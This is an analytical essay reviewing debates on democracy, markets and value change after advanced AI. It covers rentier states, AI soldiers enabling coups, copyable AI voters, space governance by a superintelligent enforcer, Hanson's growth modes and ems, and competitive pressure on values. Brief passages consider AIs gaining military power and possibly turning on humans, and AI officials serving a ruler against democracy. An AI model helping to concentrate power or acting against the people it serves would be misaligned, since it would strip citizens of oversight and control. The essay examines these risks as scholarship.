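Goldstein and Salib are right about Beblawi, and the distinction shows that ownership matters. They suggest that the government might own a single dominant AGI, a few companies might compete, cheap models might spread ownership widely, or AIs might own themselves and sell their labour. The rentier comparison comes close to fitting only if the government is the owner. Redistribution would also spread ownership, since people could use the money to buy shares in AI companies. Even if one company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib expect a majority of voters to tax or seize its profits, and they think this could be stable, since democracies already tax their highest earners heavily.

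The comparison between labour and capital has a weakness. A government that jails striking engineers loses their work, but one that seizes a data centre from owners who refuse to pay can switch the machines back on the next day. Owners can resist only while courts and police protect their property, so their power over the government depends on the government already obeying the law.

Duvenaud also argues that if state payments were people's only income, the one way to get richer would be to demand a larger share, and many citizens might become full-time activists. He thinks governments would find this so disruptive that they would look for ways to shut citizens out. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They have time, live largely on public money and vote in large numbers, yet politicians usually try to please them. But the rest of the population still works, so we can learn little from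 them about a country where almost everyone lives like a pensioner.

### Norway and the Gulf states

Norway and Saudi Arabia both have large state-owned oil industries. V-Dem ranks Norway among the three most democratic countries and Saudi Arabia in its lowest group. So a government can receive a lot of money from a natural resource and stay democratic.

Goldstein and Salib credit Norway's need for voters' consent and for help from private companies. The order of events probably matters too, as it does in Stasavage's account. Norway's parliament had controlled the government since 1884, long before drilling crews found the country's first major oil field in 1969. In Saudi Arabia, the oil money went to a monarchy that had never had to share power with a parliament.

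Kuwait is a more troubling case. It is a rentier state by Beblawi's definition, with oil providing about nine-tenths of government revenue. Yet for most of the time since 1963 it had an elected parliament that could question and remove ministers. In 2024 the emir suspended the parliament for up to four years. He did not need its consent for taxes, because Kuwaitis pay no income tax.

Larger comparisons give mixed results. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), finds that since about 1980 oil has helped autocrats stay in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), follow countries over a much longer period and find no such general tendency.

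Norway is a limited guide to a world of AI labour. Money from its oil fund covers roughly a quarter of government spending, and most of the rest comes from taxes on people and businesses in the ordinary economy. Norwegians still staff the hospitals, the army and the tax office. Their experience is good evidence that an established democracy can stay democratic after a large windfall while it still needs its people's work and taxes, but there is no example yet of a country that no longer needs them.

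### An army that never refuses

Even an autocracy like Saudi Arabia needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If a state's soldiers, police and officials were all AIs that did exactly what the head of government told them, none of them would refuse such an order.

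None of the causes in this section would protect democracy in that state. The ruler would know what everyone produced and could collect any share of it, so Stasavage's reason for calling a parliament would no longer apply. The poor could not revolt, and the AIs would have no demands of their own. Goldstein and Salib's reply about taxes would also fail, because police who always obeyed could seize the machines of owners who refused to pay. Fukuyama's reason might still apply, since the ruler could sincerely believe in liberal democracy, but the next ruler might not believe in it.

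Duvenaud's main hope is that citizens would have capable AIs too, which could warn them early and help them organise, but he doubts governments would allow it. Governments already have good reasons to stop AI from helping people build bombs, and the same controls could stop it from helping people plan an effective protest.

How easy AIs would make a coup depends a lot on what they are loyal to. AI officials that always obeyed the president would make one easy. If they always obeyed the constitution instead, a coup could be nearly impossible, because they would refuse every illegal order, as the KGB unit once refused one. A country that automated its army while voters and courts still had power could require its AIs to obey the constitution, but it would have to do so before they replaced all the soldiers who might have refused illegal orders.

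## Would markets and democracy still work in a very different world?

Markets and elections might survive the arrival of AGI but no longer do much good by the time people and AIs have settled other stars. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that these institutions would keep working, from the first decades after AGI to a time when one civilisation fills much of the reachable universe.

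They take each standard argument for markets or democracy, find the conditions it depends on, and ask whether AGI, space settlement or very fast growth would remove those conditions. In notes to an interview with them, Forethought describes their "null hypothesis" that today's institutions may already hold most of the answers.

Their historical example is the failure of Marx's predictions. Marx saw capital accumulating and wages under pressure in early industry, and expected a crisis. New kinds of work and the welfare state averted it, though nobody in 1850 could have foreseen either in detail. This is a good warning against assuming a trend will continue forever. But it is a single case, and governments adjusted partly because workers could strike or revolt.

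### What markets need

Prices carry knowledge that no one person has. When a frost in Brazil makes coffee more expensive, a café owner buys less of it without having to know about the frost. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought central planners could never match this. A planner with AGI could process far more data than Soviet officials, but Goldstein and Salib argue that someone would still have to get the knowledge out of people. You may not know what a house by the sea is worth to you until you have to choose between it and a shorter commute. Hayek later suggested that such knowledge doesn't exist until people make the choice.

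Their reply is less convincing for digital minds. If a shopper is software, a planner could show a copy of it a thousand price lists and record what the copy picks. The Forethought interview also covers whether markets are still needed once AGI can read preferences directly.

Goldstein and Salib also make an argument that does not depend on hidden knowledge. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. According to two theorems of welfare economics, well-functioning competitive markets reach such an outcome, and a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. So even a benevolent superintelligent planner could not make everyone better off than a well-functioning market would. At most, it could get the same result with fewer resources.

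Efficiency is a low standard, however. If one person owned everything and would hate to part with any of it, that would be efficient too. A lot therefore depends on redistribution, which Goldstein and Salib think taxes and transfers can handle fairly easily. But the theorems assume transfers that do not change anyone's behaviour, and real income taxes do. A planner that knew everyone's abilities could redistribute without this effect, so it might do better than a real tax office even if it could not improve on the outcome the theorems describe.

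Markets also reward invention, because a firm with a better product takes customers from its rivals. If nothing were left to invent, this advantage would disappear. The end of scarcity would be a more basic threat, since prices are pointless when everyone can have everything. Goldstein and Salib doubt scarcity will end. Someone with a thousand planets may still slightly prefer a thousand and one, and if the population grows as fast as the economy, the average person will not be much richer.

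### Harms that spread

Markets work badly when a deal harms people who have no part in it, as when a factory's smoke drifts over its neighbours. Goldstein and Salib expect such externalities to become easier to manage. AI could help governments tax the harm by measuring it accurately, and could make it easier for the neighbours to bargain with the factory. Most harms are also local, while a scientific discovery can benefit everyone, and a larger population can share its cost. Agents who expected to live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to care about the distant future.

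Some harms would reach beyond a single star system. In a post on governing space, Forethought (2026) warns that settlers might burn up much of a star's energy in a race to claim other stars. A reckless civilisation might also trigger vacuum decay, a change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Physicists do not know whether anyone could do this, and Forethought mentions one estimate of about a 25% chance that it is possible. If it is, even a tiny risk in each star system would be serious across billions of galaxies, and a tax on the damage would not help because nobody would be left to collect it.

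### Who would own space?

MacAskill (2025) says in *Better Futures* that a truly great future is a narrow target, and that decisions about space are among those that could determine whether we reach it. Goldstein and Salib quote his fear of "seizers keepers", in which the first country or company to grab resources in space keeps them indefinitely. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author at Forethought, mention collective ownership and equal shares for everyone as alternatives, without endorsing them.

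Goldstein and Salib prefer private property in medium-sized parcels, even if the first to arrive get them. They argue that people have little reason to look after property everyone owns, and that if billions of people each held a small share of a star, a few of them could block any project. They don't think early ownership decides who benefits in the end. Rockefeller's Standard Oil once dominated the oil industry, but it no longer does. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, and anyone who hoards it gives others a reason to invent a substitute. Forethought's notes add that Goldstein and Salib think auctions might work better than equal shares. They also doubt that anyone could monopolise a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting a star, because newcomers could always add more collectors.

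The comparison with oil has limits. Inventors can find substitutes for oil but not for matter and energy in general, and a star gives out a limited amount of light. Once collectors surround it, a newcomer can get light only by taking it from someone else. American courts could also break up Standard Oil in 1911 because its refineries and directors were within reach of the police.

Distance makes that kind of enforcement much harder. Forethought notes that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years. Suppose someone on Earth agrees to run a project for a partner in the Andromeda galaxy in return for the same favour. If the partner cheats, the news will take over two million years to reach Earth. Taxes for shared projects would be just as difficult to collect.

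Forethought proposes sending a superintelligent "nightwatchman" with every probe that leaves the solar system. This AI would stay more powerful than its colony. It would stop the colonists from seizing other people's stars or building anything that could destroy the universe, and otherwise leave them to govern themselves. It could also enforce contracts between stars and perhaps collect taxes. Forethought accepts that this would lock in a legal code and might require a lot of surveillance, and that a design error could affect every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code.

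Without something like this, a liberal order could exist around each star but could hardly exist between stars. This fits well with Goldstein and Salib's own sketch, in which shared rules get weaker as federations get larger. But a market in whole star systems would need an enforcer that colonists could not vote out, which is an odd foundation for a liberal order.

### Would anyone still trade?

Goldstein and Salib also disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse over whether there would be anything to trade. Most people value each extra unit of a thing less the more they have, so someone with a million stars and no art would swap a few stars for some paintings. But two civilisations might each want as many resources as possible, value the last star as much as the first, and not care when they get them. As Goldstein and Salib describe the argument, any exchange of stars between them would help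 one only by hurting the other, so each would keep what it started with forever.

Goldstein and Salib answer that this assumes a fixed total, but specialisation and invention can increase it. Suppose each civilisation has 100 stars and gets one unit of what it values from each. One discovers how to get 10% more from every star. The other builds a faster probe, which can reach 10 extra stars before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. If they keep these advances to themselves, each ends up with 110 units. If they swap, and there are enough unclaimed stars for both, each gets 110 × 1.1 = 121.

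The two sides would have plenty to trade while there were still discoveries to make and places to reach. But once both had the best possible technology and had claimed every star in range, the original argument would apply again. Trade would also do little to narrow the gap between them. If one side had started with 1,000 stars and the other with 10, both would get richer, but MacAskill's worry about who gets there first would remain.

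### What elections are good for

One standard argument for democracy is that a crowd of voters knows more than any one of them. If each voter has a 55% chance of picking the better of two policies, and they judge independently, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. Goldstein and Salib think this argument will weaken because technology should make individual predictions very accurate. A single AI adviser that was right 99.9% of the time would do about as well as the 1,001 voters. If voters all asked the same AI, they would no longer be judging independently, so they would add almost nothing to its answer.

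Elections also affect leaders' incentives, and this argument does not require well-informed voters. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs.

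In a hypothetical country of 1,000 people, the leader can divide 1,000 coins among supporters or spend them on public goods such as roads and research. Each coin spent on public goods gives every resident a benefit worth a hundredth of a coin.

| | Supporters needed | Private payments give each supporter | Public goods give each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 20 | 50 coins | 10 coins |
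| Democracy | 501 | 2 coins | 10 coins |

The same selfish leader would pay off the generals in an autocracy and build roads in a democracy. With these numbers, public goods cost less than paying supporters individually whenever the leader needs more than 100 of them. An autocrat may not even have to pay the full 50 coins, because supporters who help a rival into power cannot be sure of a place in the new inner circle. If the rival could choose any 20 of the 1,000 residents, their chances might be as low as 2%.

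Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why markets and democracy would stop working in the far future. But one possible reason is that humans and AIs may need different things. If a country had 400 human voters and 600 AI voters, a leader could win with AI votes alone by providing cheap electricity, even while letting the air become unbreathable.

Elections also let people correct mistakes. Voters may be unable to judge a policy in advance, but they can usually tell when things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the far future, when there will be more ways to go wrong and a dictator might live for thousands of years.

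Very fast growth is a problem for this argument. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow sixteenfold in a four-year term, as much as it would in about 94 years at today's more usual 3%. Voters would judge a government long after its decisions had changed the world around them. More frequent elections might help, especially if some voters were AIs that could think quickly, but voters still couldn't call back a probe that had left for another galaxy.

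Democracy also helps groups that disagree to live together. They can bargain in parliament, and the losers still have rights and can hope to win next time. With enhanced humans and many kinds of AI, there may be much more to disagree about, and fighting could be far more destructive. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect compromise to become more valuable. They also hope that open debate will lead to better values, because groups that avoid argument tend to shrink. They acknowledge that this works only if debate favours what is true over what is merely catchy.

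### Voters who can be copied

Goldstein and Salib think markets could absorb AIs fairly easily. If an AI does only what its owner wants, the law can punish the owner for what the AI does. If it has goals of its own, the law could give it rights and duties, including property it could lose. Courts would first have to decide what counts as one AI, since a single program may run as a million copies.

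Elections are harder to adapt. About 155 million people voted in the American presidential election of 2024. Suppose AIs could vote, and running a copy long enough to register and cast a ballot cost $100. Matching the whole human vote would cost about $15.5 billion, roughly what candidates, parties and outside groups spent on that year's federal elections. If the human vote split 51 to 49, someone could reverse the result with just over 3.1 million copies, at a cost of about $310 million. The other side would respond with its own copies, so whoever could buy the most computing power would win.

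This would remove most of the benefits of elections. Leaders would need support only from the few people who owned the machines, so they would have no reason to provide public goods for anyone else. Giving poor people the vote would also no longer work as a promise to share wealth with them.

Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies, including denying the vote to AIs that do the bidding of a particular person, since that person already has a vote. This seems right, but an AI with supposedly independent views might still have been built to agree with its maker, and officials would have to find out whether it had been.

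A country could also cap the share of the total vote that goes to AIs. This would protect humans from being outvoted by AIs alone, but AIs or their makers would still have a reason to produce copies, in order to dominate the AI share. If the cap were one-third, whoever controlled that third would need just over a quarter of the human vote to win a majority.

Limits on copying would deal with the cause more directly. But they would require close inspection of computers, and a country that adopted them might fall behind one that did not.

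Another idea is to make copies differ from their originals in random ways. If 60% of copies shared their maker's politics and 40% had the opposite view, ten million copies would give their maker a net two million votes. Buying an election would cost five times as much as it would with exact copies, which might not stop a rich buyer. Making copies to gain votes would be pointless only if the copies were no more likely than anyone else to agree with their maker.

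Finally, the law could require every new AI to hold basic liberal values. Schools already try to teach these values to children, but children can reject them. Whoever wrote the list of values for AIs would have much more influence over later politics than any school board.

Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would have to go into a constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them. They argue that all sides should want such rules if buying votes is expensive and nobody knows who would win. A company that expected to own most of the world's computers would have less reason to agree, so the rules would be easier to pass early.

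Whether the result would still be a liberal democracy depends mainly on whether the AIs have interests that matter morally, which Goldstein and Salib leave open. If they do not, a cap on their votes takes nothing from anyone, and the public can still remove its rulers. If they do, the cap is harder to defend. With ten billion humans, a trillion AIs and a one-third cap, each human vote would count for 200 AI votes. Most people still call the United States a democracy of some kind, though a voter in Wyoming has nearly 70 times the weight of a Californian in Senate elections. But AIs would make up 99% of the population and could never win an election on their own, and a country that treated 99% of its human adults this way would not count as a democracy today.

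Still, giving each copy an equal vote would be worse, because it would hand power to whoever made the copies. Liberal democracy has relied on people being slow and expensive to produce and often disagreeing with their parents. If that is no longer true of most citizens, equal votes and fair elections may be incompatible.

### Good institutions can still disappear

Even if Goldstein and Salib are right about how well liberal institutions would work, those institutions might not last. Foraging gave way to farming even though early farmers ate worse than foragers.

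Goldstein and Salib can answer that liberal societies have adapted to every big economic change so far. But Acemoglu told Mounk, in *Daron Acemoglu on Why Liberalism Became a Victim of Its Own Success*, that liberal democracy failed to adjust when industrial economies became post-industrial, and that it depends on shared prosperity in a way that dictatorships do not. Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator at the Financial Times, told Mounk, in *Martin Wolf on Democratic Capitalism After Trump*, that democracy grew out of the power of educated, organised workers, and that this foundation has been weakening. If Wolf is right, the welfare state that Marx failed to predict owed a lot to a balance of power that AGI could end.

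Selectorate theory supports the same conclusion. Forethought's notes list among the interview's topics why AGI could make autocracy more competitive. Loyal AI officials and soldiers would remove the ruler's need for a human winning coalition. In the example above, the autocrat would need no supporters instead of 20 and could keep all 1,000 coins. The theory explains why democracies treat people well, but it also implies that rulers with obedient AIs would have a strong reason to get rid of democracy.

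### If preferences change

The economic half of the argument has a different weakness, because efficiency measures how well an economy satisfies the preferences people already have. It cannot show that one set of preferences is better than another. Suppose a firm edits digital workers to enjoy working all day for just enough money to pay for the computers they run on. They would refuse an offer of shorter hours and higher pay. A market that gave them the life they wanted would be efficient, even if that life seems bleak to us.

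Goldstein and Salib partly accept this. They say that if welfare consists of things such as pleasure, art or friendship, rather than satisfied preferences, efficient markets could lead people away from it. They also think the case for liberalism doesn't depend much on moral progress, because markets serve selfish people well too. That is true of selfish people with ordinary human wants, such as food, company and time off, but it is much less reassuring if sellers can design their customers' wants.

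*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly predicts that markets will stay useful wherever goods are scarce and knowledge is scattered, but warns that a market with no friction could very efficiently serve preferences that have been manipulated. It proposes that democratic institutions set minimum standards and rights within which markets operate. That would help only if voters' preferences were safe from manipulation too.

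Freedom might be a better basis for liberalism than efficiency. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt argues that people who care about the far future should be liberals, particularly when unsure about the facts or about morality. He also argues that protecting future people's freedom can justify some limits on ours. Basing liberalism on freedom avoids the need to measure how well a market satisfies preferences. But the edited workers may be free to leave and never want to. To protect them, a liberal state would have to decide which desires nobody may build into a mind, and liberals have usually let people decide for themselves what to want.

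## Why might future change be stranger than past change?

Robin Hanson thinks our descendants will come to want things that seem strange or bleak to us even if nobody ever edits a mind. He made the argument in 2023, when ChatGPT had made many people afraid of AI that did not share human goals. He replied that our human descendants were never going to share our goals either. He relies on three premises:

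- Humans are culturally plastic. Anthropologists have shown that people can grow up with a very wide range of values and ways of life.
- Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at a rate that roughly followed the growth of technology and the economy.
- Within a century or so, that growth will probably become more than fifty times faster.

If he is right, people with very different values could appear while some of us are still alive, and they would be more powerful than we are.

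Even slow change might make the far future very different from the present. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested to Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, that people can accept a change of 1% per generation even though the changes eventually add up to something very different. If each generation kept 99% of the last one's values, and lost values never came back, 37% would remain after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, and almost none after 1,000 generations. The third premise mainly affects whether this takes millennia or decades.

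The second premise is doubtful in its simple form. Hanson counts seven or eight doublings of world output during the farming era, but Morris argues that attitudes toward rank and sex stayed broadly similar until industry replaced farming. So values may depend more on the kind of economy people live in than on how many times output has doubled, and the important question is whether a new kind of economy is coming.

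### Growth modes

Hanson's main evidence that one is coming is a statistical model. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took 54 estimates of world output between two million BC and the present and fitted a few periods of steady exponential growth to them. He calls these periods growth modes. In round numbers, they look like this:

| Mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
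|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 67 times |

If growth sped up by 67 times again, the economy would double about every 12 weeks. If it sped up by 250 times, it would double about every three weeks and grow roughly 100,000-fold in a year.

Hanson's published figures are even shorter, at 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In his preferred version of the model, industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the 15-year figure reflects an unfinished transition from farming. He also treats the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, which gives him a third speed-up to extrapolate from. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives "a week to a month", but its starting figures, a 15-year doubling time and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, would give three weeks to three months.

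Two transitions are weak evidence for a pattern. Someone in 1700 who knew only about the move from hunting to farming could have predicted that the next mode would also be 250 times faster, with a doubling time of four years. That would have been a remarkable forecast for 1700, but wrong by a factor of almost four. The growth of brains doesn't help much as a third case, because it isn't economic growth. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". In the abstract of Hanson (2000), a later version of the paper, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

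He tested the model on the past. Using only data up to 1900, his preferred version predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but it grew 37-fold. A simpler version predicted 35-fold growth. The preferred version also puts the midpoint of the shift to industry at 2020. At the midpoint, its formula averages the growth rates of farming and industry, so the economy should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years. It has recently grown about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry therefore looks too short, and so do the forecasts he derives from it.

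There may not be separate modes of economic growth. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could also explain why modern growth is so much faster than earlier growth. A contributor to the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that researchers in this field, including Hanson, rarely test systematically how well their curves fit. The historical record seems to support little beyond the more cautious argument in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, that even if we trust none of the models, growth has sped up greatly before and so has some chance of doing so again.

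### What could cause another speed-up?

Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that most inventions could not transform a rich economy, because farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up only a small part of it. Most income in rich countries goes to workers, however, so a machine that could replace most of them would affect nearly everything. It takes about twenty years to raise and train a person, but a factory could produce trained machine workers on demand. Computing also gets cheaper much faster than the economy grows, and it would improve even faster if most workers were machines run by computers.

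Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that forecasts of this kind depend on a "knife-edge" assumption. If machines do all the work, output depends only on the amount of capital, *K*. Suppose output is proportional to *K*^α. If α is exactly 1, doubling the machines doubles output and growth never slows, but if α is even slightly below 1, each new machine adds less than the last and growth eventually fades.

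This is a good objection to permanent explosive growth but a weaker objection to a temporary burst. If α is 0.95 and owners reinvest a constant share of output, a thousandfold increase in capital reduces the growth rate by only about 30%. A burst of that size would be more than enough to produce a new kind of economy.

A larger problem for the claim that change will speed up even without AI is that Hanson considers cheap artificial minds the only plausible cause of a speed-up. He has more recently forecast that innovation will nearly stop if population falls before human-level AI arrives. Without artificial minds, his argument therefore has to rely on plasticity and a great deal of time.

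### Minds that can be copied, edited and merged

Until now, every culture has passed from one human brain to another, slowly and with mistakes. Digital minds would remove most of these limits. A company could train one good digital lawyer and make a million copies the same day. It could also edit the lawyer to enjoy working on dull contracts. Two copies that had spent a month on different cases might be able to merge their memories and continue as one mind, though nobody knows whether this would work with minds like ours. Digital minds would not age, so the founders of a firm or a religion could still be running it centuries later.

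These abilities could speed up or slow down changes in values. Editing could make changes in an afternoon that once took generations, while founders who never died could resist change for much longer than human founders. These abilities would also disrupt laws that assume each person has one body and one life. If a man borrows money, copies himself and then merges with a copy of someone else, it is not obvious who owes the debt.

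Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one such society in detail. An em, short for emulation, is a digital mind that engineers make by scanning a particular human brain and modelling its cells on a computer. Hanson assumes this technology arrives before any other kind of human-level AI, then applies ordinary economics and social science to it.

Most ems in the book are copies of perhaps a thousand or fewer unusually productive people. They spend most of their time working, typically at about a thousand times human speed. An em with a busy day ahead may make a short-lived copy, called a spur, to do a few hours' work. The spur then ends or retires to a much slower speed, which is cheaper to run. Ems may see a spur's ending as more like forgetting an afternoon than dying.

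Competition keeps wages low, because an employer can always make another copy of the best worker. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimates that pay in a similar society would barely cover a few watts of power, a network connection, occasional spare parts and the rent on a body a few millimetres tall. Billions of these workers might live in a space the size of one skyscraper. Few could afford to live indefinitely, though it would be possible in principle.

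Few ems could afford children either, and they would not need them to replace workers. In the book, ems still have friends and lovers, but the clan, made up of all the copies of one person, takes over much of the family's role. Clan members trust one another unusually well and can learn from one another's careers and marriages.

Clans are also natural political blocs, since copies of one person tend to agree. Fast minds hold many of the powerful positions, because ordinary humans would take so long to decide that their decisions would be out of date. In the article, Hanson leaves the legal status of copied workers open. Depending on local politics, they might be slaves, illegal residents, or free minds that lose their bodies if they miss a payment. Ordinary humans could no longer live on wages, but those who owned property or shares could become rich very quickly.

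This society keeps property and trade, which are half of a minimal liberal order. It is much less certain that the public could remove its rulers, since a few clans might make up most of the public.

The pace of change would also feel different depending on how fast a mind runs. The economy in the book doubles about every month, which would bewilder a human. But to an em running a thousand times faster, that month lasts about 83 years, so the economy seems to grow more slowly than ours does to us. Hanson thinks the era might last only a calendar year or two before something else replaces it, but such an em could experience up to two thousand years in that time.

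Companies have since built AI by training programs on human writing instead of scanning brains, so the first digital workers are not copies of particular people. Much of Hanson's economic reasoning still applies, because these programs are also cheap to copy. But his ems gossip, fall in love and commit crimes because they are copies of humans, and other digital minds may not have similar inner lives.

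### Do people underestimate future change?

Some psychologists think people generally tend to assume that change ends with the present. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people about changes in their personalities, values and tastes. In the part about values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values, such as success, security and pleasure. Some then estimated how they would have rated them ten years earlier, and others predicted how they would rate them ten years later.

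The researchers compared, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change over the next decade with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing over the previous one. People predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50.

The older people don't seem to have exaggerated how much their personalities had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against another survey, which had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the similarity between the two tests was 0.52. When people compared their present personalities with the ones they remembered having, the similarity was almost the same, at 0.51. It was 0.65 when they compared their present personalities with the ones they expected to have, so they seem to have predicted too little change.

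Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, is not convinced that people underestimate how much they will change. The two surveys being compared used different questionnaires, and there was no such comparison for values. People may also expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose you are sure that your rating of tradition will move by two points but don't know whether it will go up or down. Your best single guess is today's rating, so a researcher would record that you expect no change.

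Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They asked another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed, or would change, as a person, and found the same gap. That answers much of it, though the question was about the whole person, not values.

*Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (Guo and Spina, 2019) asked about values directly. On a scale from 1 to 7, British students rated their change over the last ten years at 5.1 and their expected change over the next ten at 3.8. Chinese students in Macau rated both at almost exactly 4.7. If this difference between the groups is real, culture partly explains the illusion that we will change less in the future than we did in the past.

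Studies that follow people over time disagree about whether the illusion exists for life satisfaction. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) concluded that most Americans had predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson) concluded the opposite from the same data. The evidence for the illusion is better for personality. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans expect personality to change less over a lifetime than almost anything else they were asked about. Records of 166,971 people in four countries show that personality changes about as much as income or life satisfaction, and often more.

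None of this shows that people underestimate changes in a whole society. Jarrett raises that doubt, and the psychologist Leaf Van Boven told SciTechDaily that people don't hold the same belief about others. Someone could be sure they will keep their own values for life and still expect their grandchildren to have very different ones.

Danaher has more direct evidence that people neglect changes in social values. He points out that writers on the future often expect enormous changes in technology but little change in what people care about. For example, people discussing AI risk often assume that human values are fairly fixed. He proposes a field called axiological futurism, after axiology, the theory of what is good and bad. It would systematically study which values future civilisations might hold and how they might move from one set to another.

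He would start with what people think is good and who they think can be harmed, because he thinks beliefs about duty largely follow from those views. For instance, people who come to believe that animals can suffer start to see their treatment of animals as a moral question. Some alternatives to liberal values already exist. Many Buddhist communities place little value on the individual self or on righteous anger, while liberal communities value both.

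Danaher argues that we can imagine values outside our own moral outlook, as historians and anthropologists do all the time. A historian can work out what it was like to believe that the sun goes round the earth without believing it. Danaher accepts that precise forecasts are out of reach and aims only to describe the possibilities. Doing so would not show how likely liberal values are to last, but it might stop people from assuming that they will last simply because nobody has described an alternative.

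### Would deeper values stay fixed?

If Katja Grace is right that a core of human values hardly changes, there is a limit to how strange our descendants can become. In Lantz's account, she enjoys broccoli and would not mind coming to prefer some other food, but she would mind if she stopped enjoying food altogether. She suspects that human values stay within limits because humans are a particular kind of animal, whereas an AI could want anything. She is sure that a world where nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger would lack whatever she cares about.

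Hanson replies that people don't know which of their goals are the deep ones. For example, they may not know whether they want money so that others will like them or want to be liked so that they can make money. He also thinks it would be cheap to give AIs experiences, and that customers would pay for it. Grace is doubtful, and says people might even prefer a cook or driver who felt nothing.

Hanson shows that people would struggle to list their core values, but they may still have some. Human biology is a good reason to expect some limits to change, since babies will still need care and adults will still want food and company, but this holds only while biology stays the same. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for a future without digital minds or genetic engineering, which is also where Hanson's case for rapid change is weakest.

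The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that values have changed but doubts that the change would horrify our ancestors. He thinks an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock of the modern world, see a lot of good in it and, after thinking it over, accept most of its values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson answers that they would hate how we have abandoned their gods, neglect our family lines, talk back to our elders, and put romance before family duty.

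Mowshowitz thinks many of those customs had practical purposes, so a Greek who worshipped Apollo to get something in return would be willing to stop after learning that it no longer served any purpose. Hanson doubts that people saw marriage, war or death in practical terms. Aaronson partly agrees with Mowshowitz and suggests that Plato might find the modern world ordinary after living in it for ten years.

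Nobody can test whether ancient people would come to share modern liberal values, but migrants offer a partial test. Some people who move from a traditional village to a liberal city adopt its values, while others keep their old ones for life. Even if most ancient people would adopt liberal values, their brains were very like ours. Hanson himself raises the possibility that a wider range of minds would not converge in the same way.

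### Human descendants and AI descendants

Hanson thinks it is unfair to demand that AIs keep human values forever, since people would not demand this of their own grandchildren. He argues that the first AIs will resemble us because companies will design them to fill jobs and social roles that humans created. Much later AIs may be very strange, but he objects to comparing them with today's humans, because humans may also be very strange by then.

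The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the point about humans seriously, though he suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancients would be. He also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that AIs will fit into the human economy to claiming that they will have similar values. A butler can serve a family perfectly for thirty years without caring what happens to them, so his service is weak evidence of what he would do with the house if he inherited it.

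Carlsmith also doubts that laws and social pressure would keep protecting people if AIs held most of the military power. In the comments on his essay, a reader defends Hanson by arguing that AIs might never act as one group. Clever people could in theory band together against everyone else, but they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. Similar divisions among AIs would make a united attack on humans less likely, though this is less reassuring if the AIs form rival groups and none of them cares much about people.

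Human descendants might abandon elections, marriage and all of today's religions, but unless they changed their biology, they would still start life as children who depend on others for care. AI descendants need not share even that with us. Training on human writing starts them off with a great deal of human culture, but whoever builds later versions can choose how much of it to keep.

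## What would survive long competition?

Companies that build AI can choose which human values to preserve in it only if those values don't make it much less competitive. Suppose one firm makes digital lawyers that insist on free evenings, and a rival makes equally good ones that don't. The first firm will probably have to drop the free evenings or lose its clients, even if everyone who works there likes the idea. If this kind of pressure shaped the whole world, against almost everyone's wishes, the result would be what Assadi calls an evolutionary future.

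Assadi's main historical example is farming, because no one decided that the world should farm. The scientist Jared Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because nobody was in a position to choose. Stone Age people could not agree on a worldwide ban, and no single group could safely refuse to farm while others did. Some families probably took up planting willingly because it gave them more food that year, but they did not choose the crowded, sickly villages that followed.

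A future can include plenty of competition without being evolutionary in this sense. Countries set up markets and elections deliberately, and can change the rules if they dislike the results. A compromise between great powers also counts as a choice, even if none of them gets exactly what it wants. But competition might change what people or AIs value. If they later gained control over their future, they would choose according to values that competition had given them.

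### Three ways to prevent it

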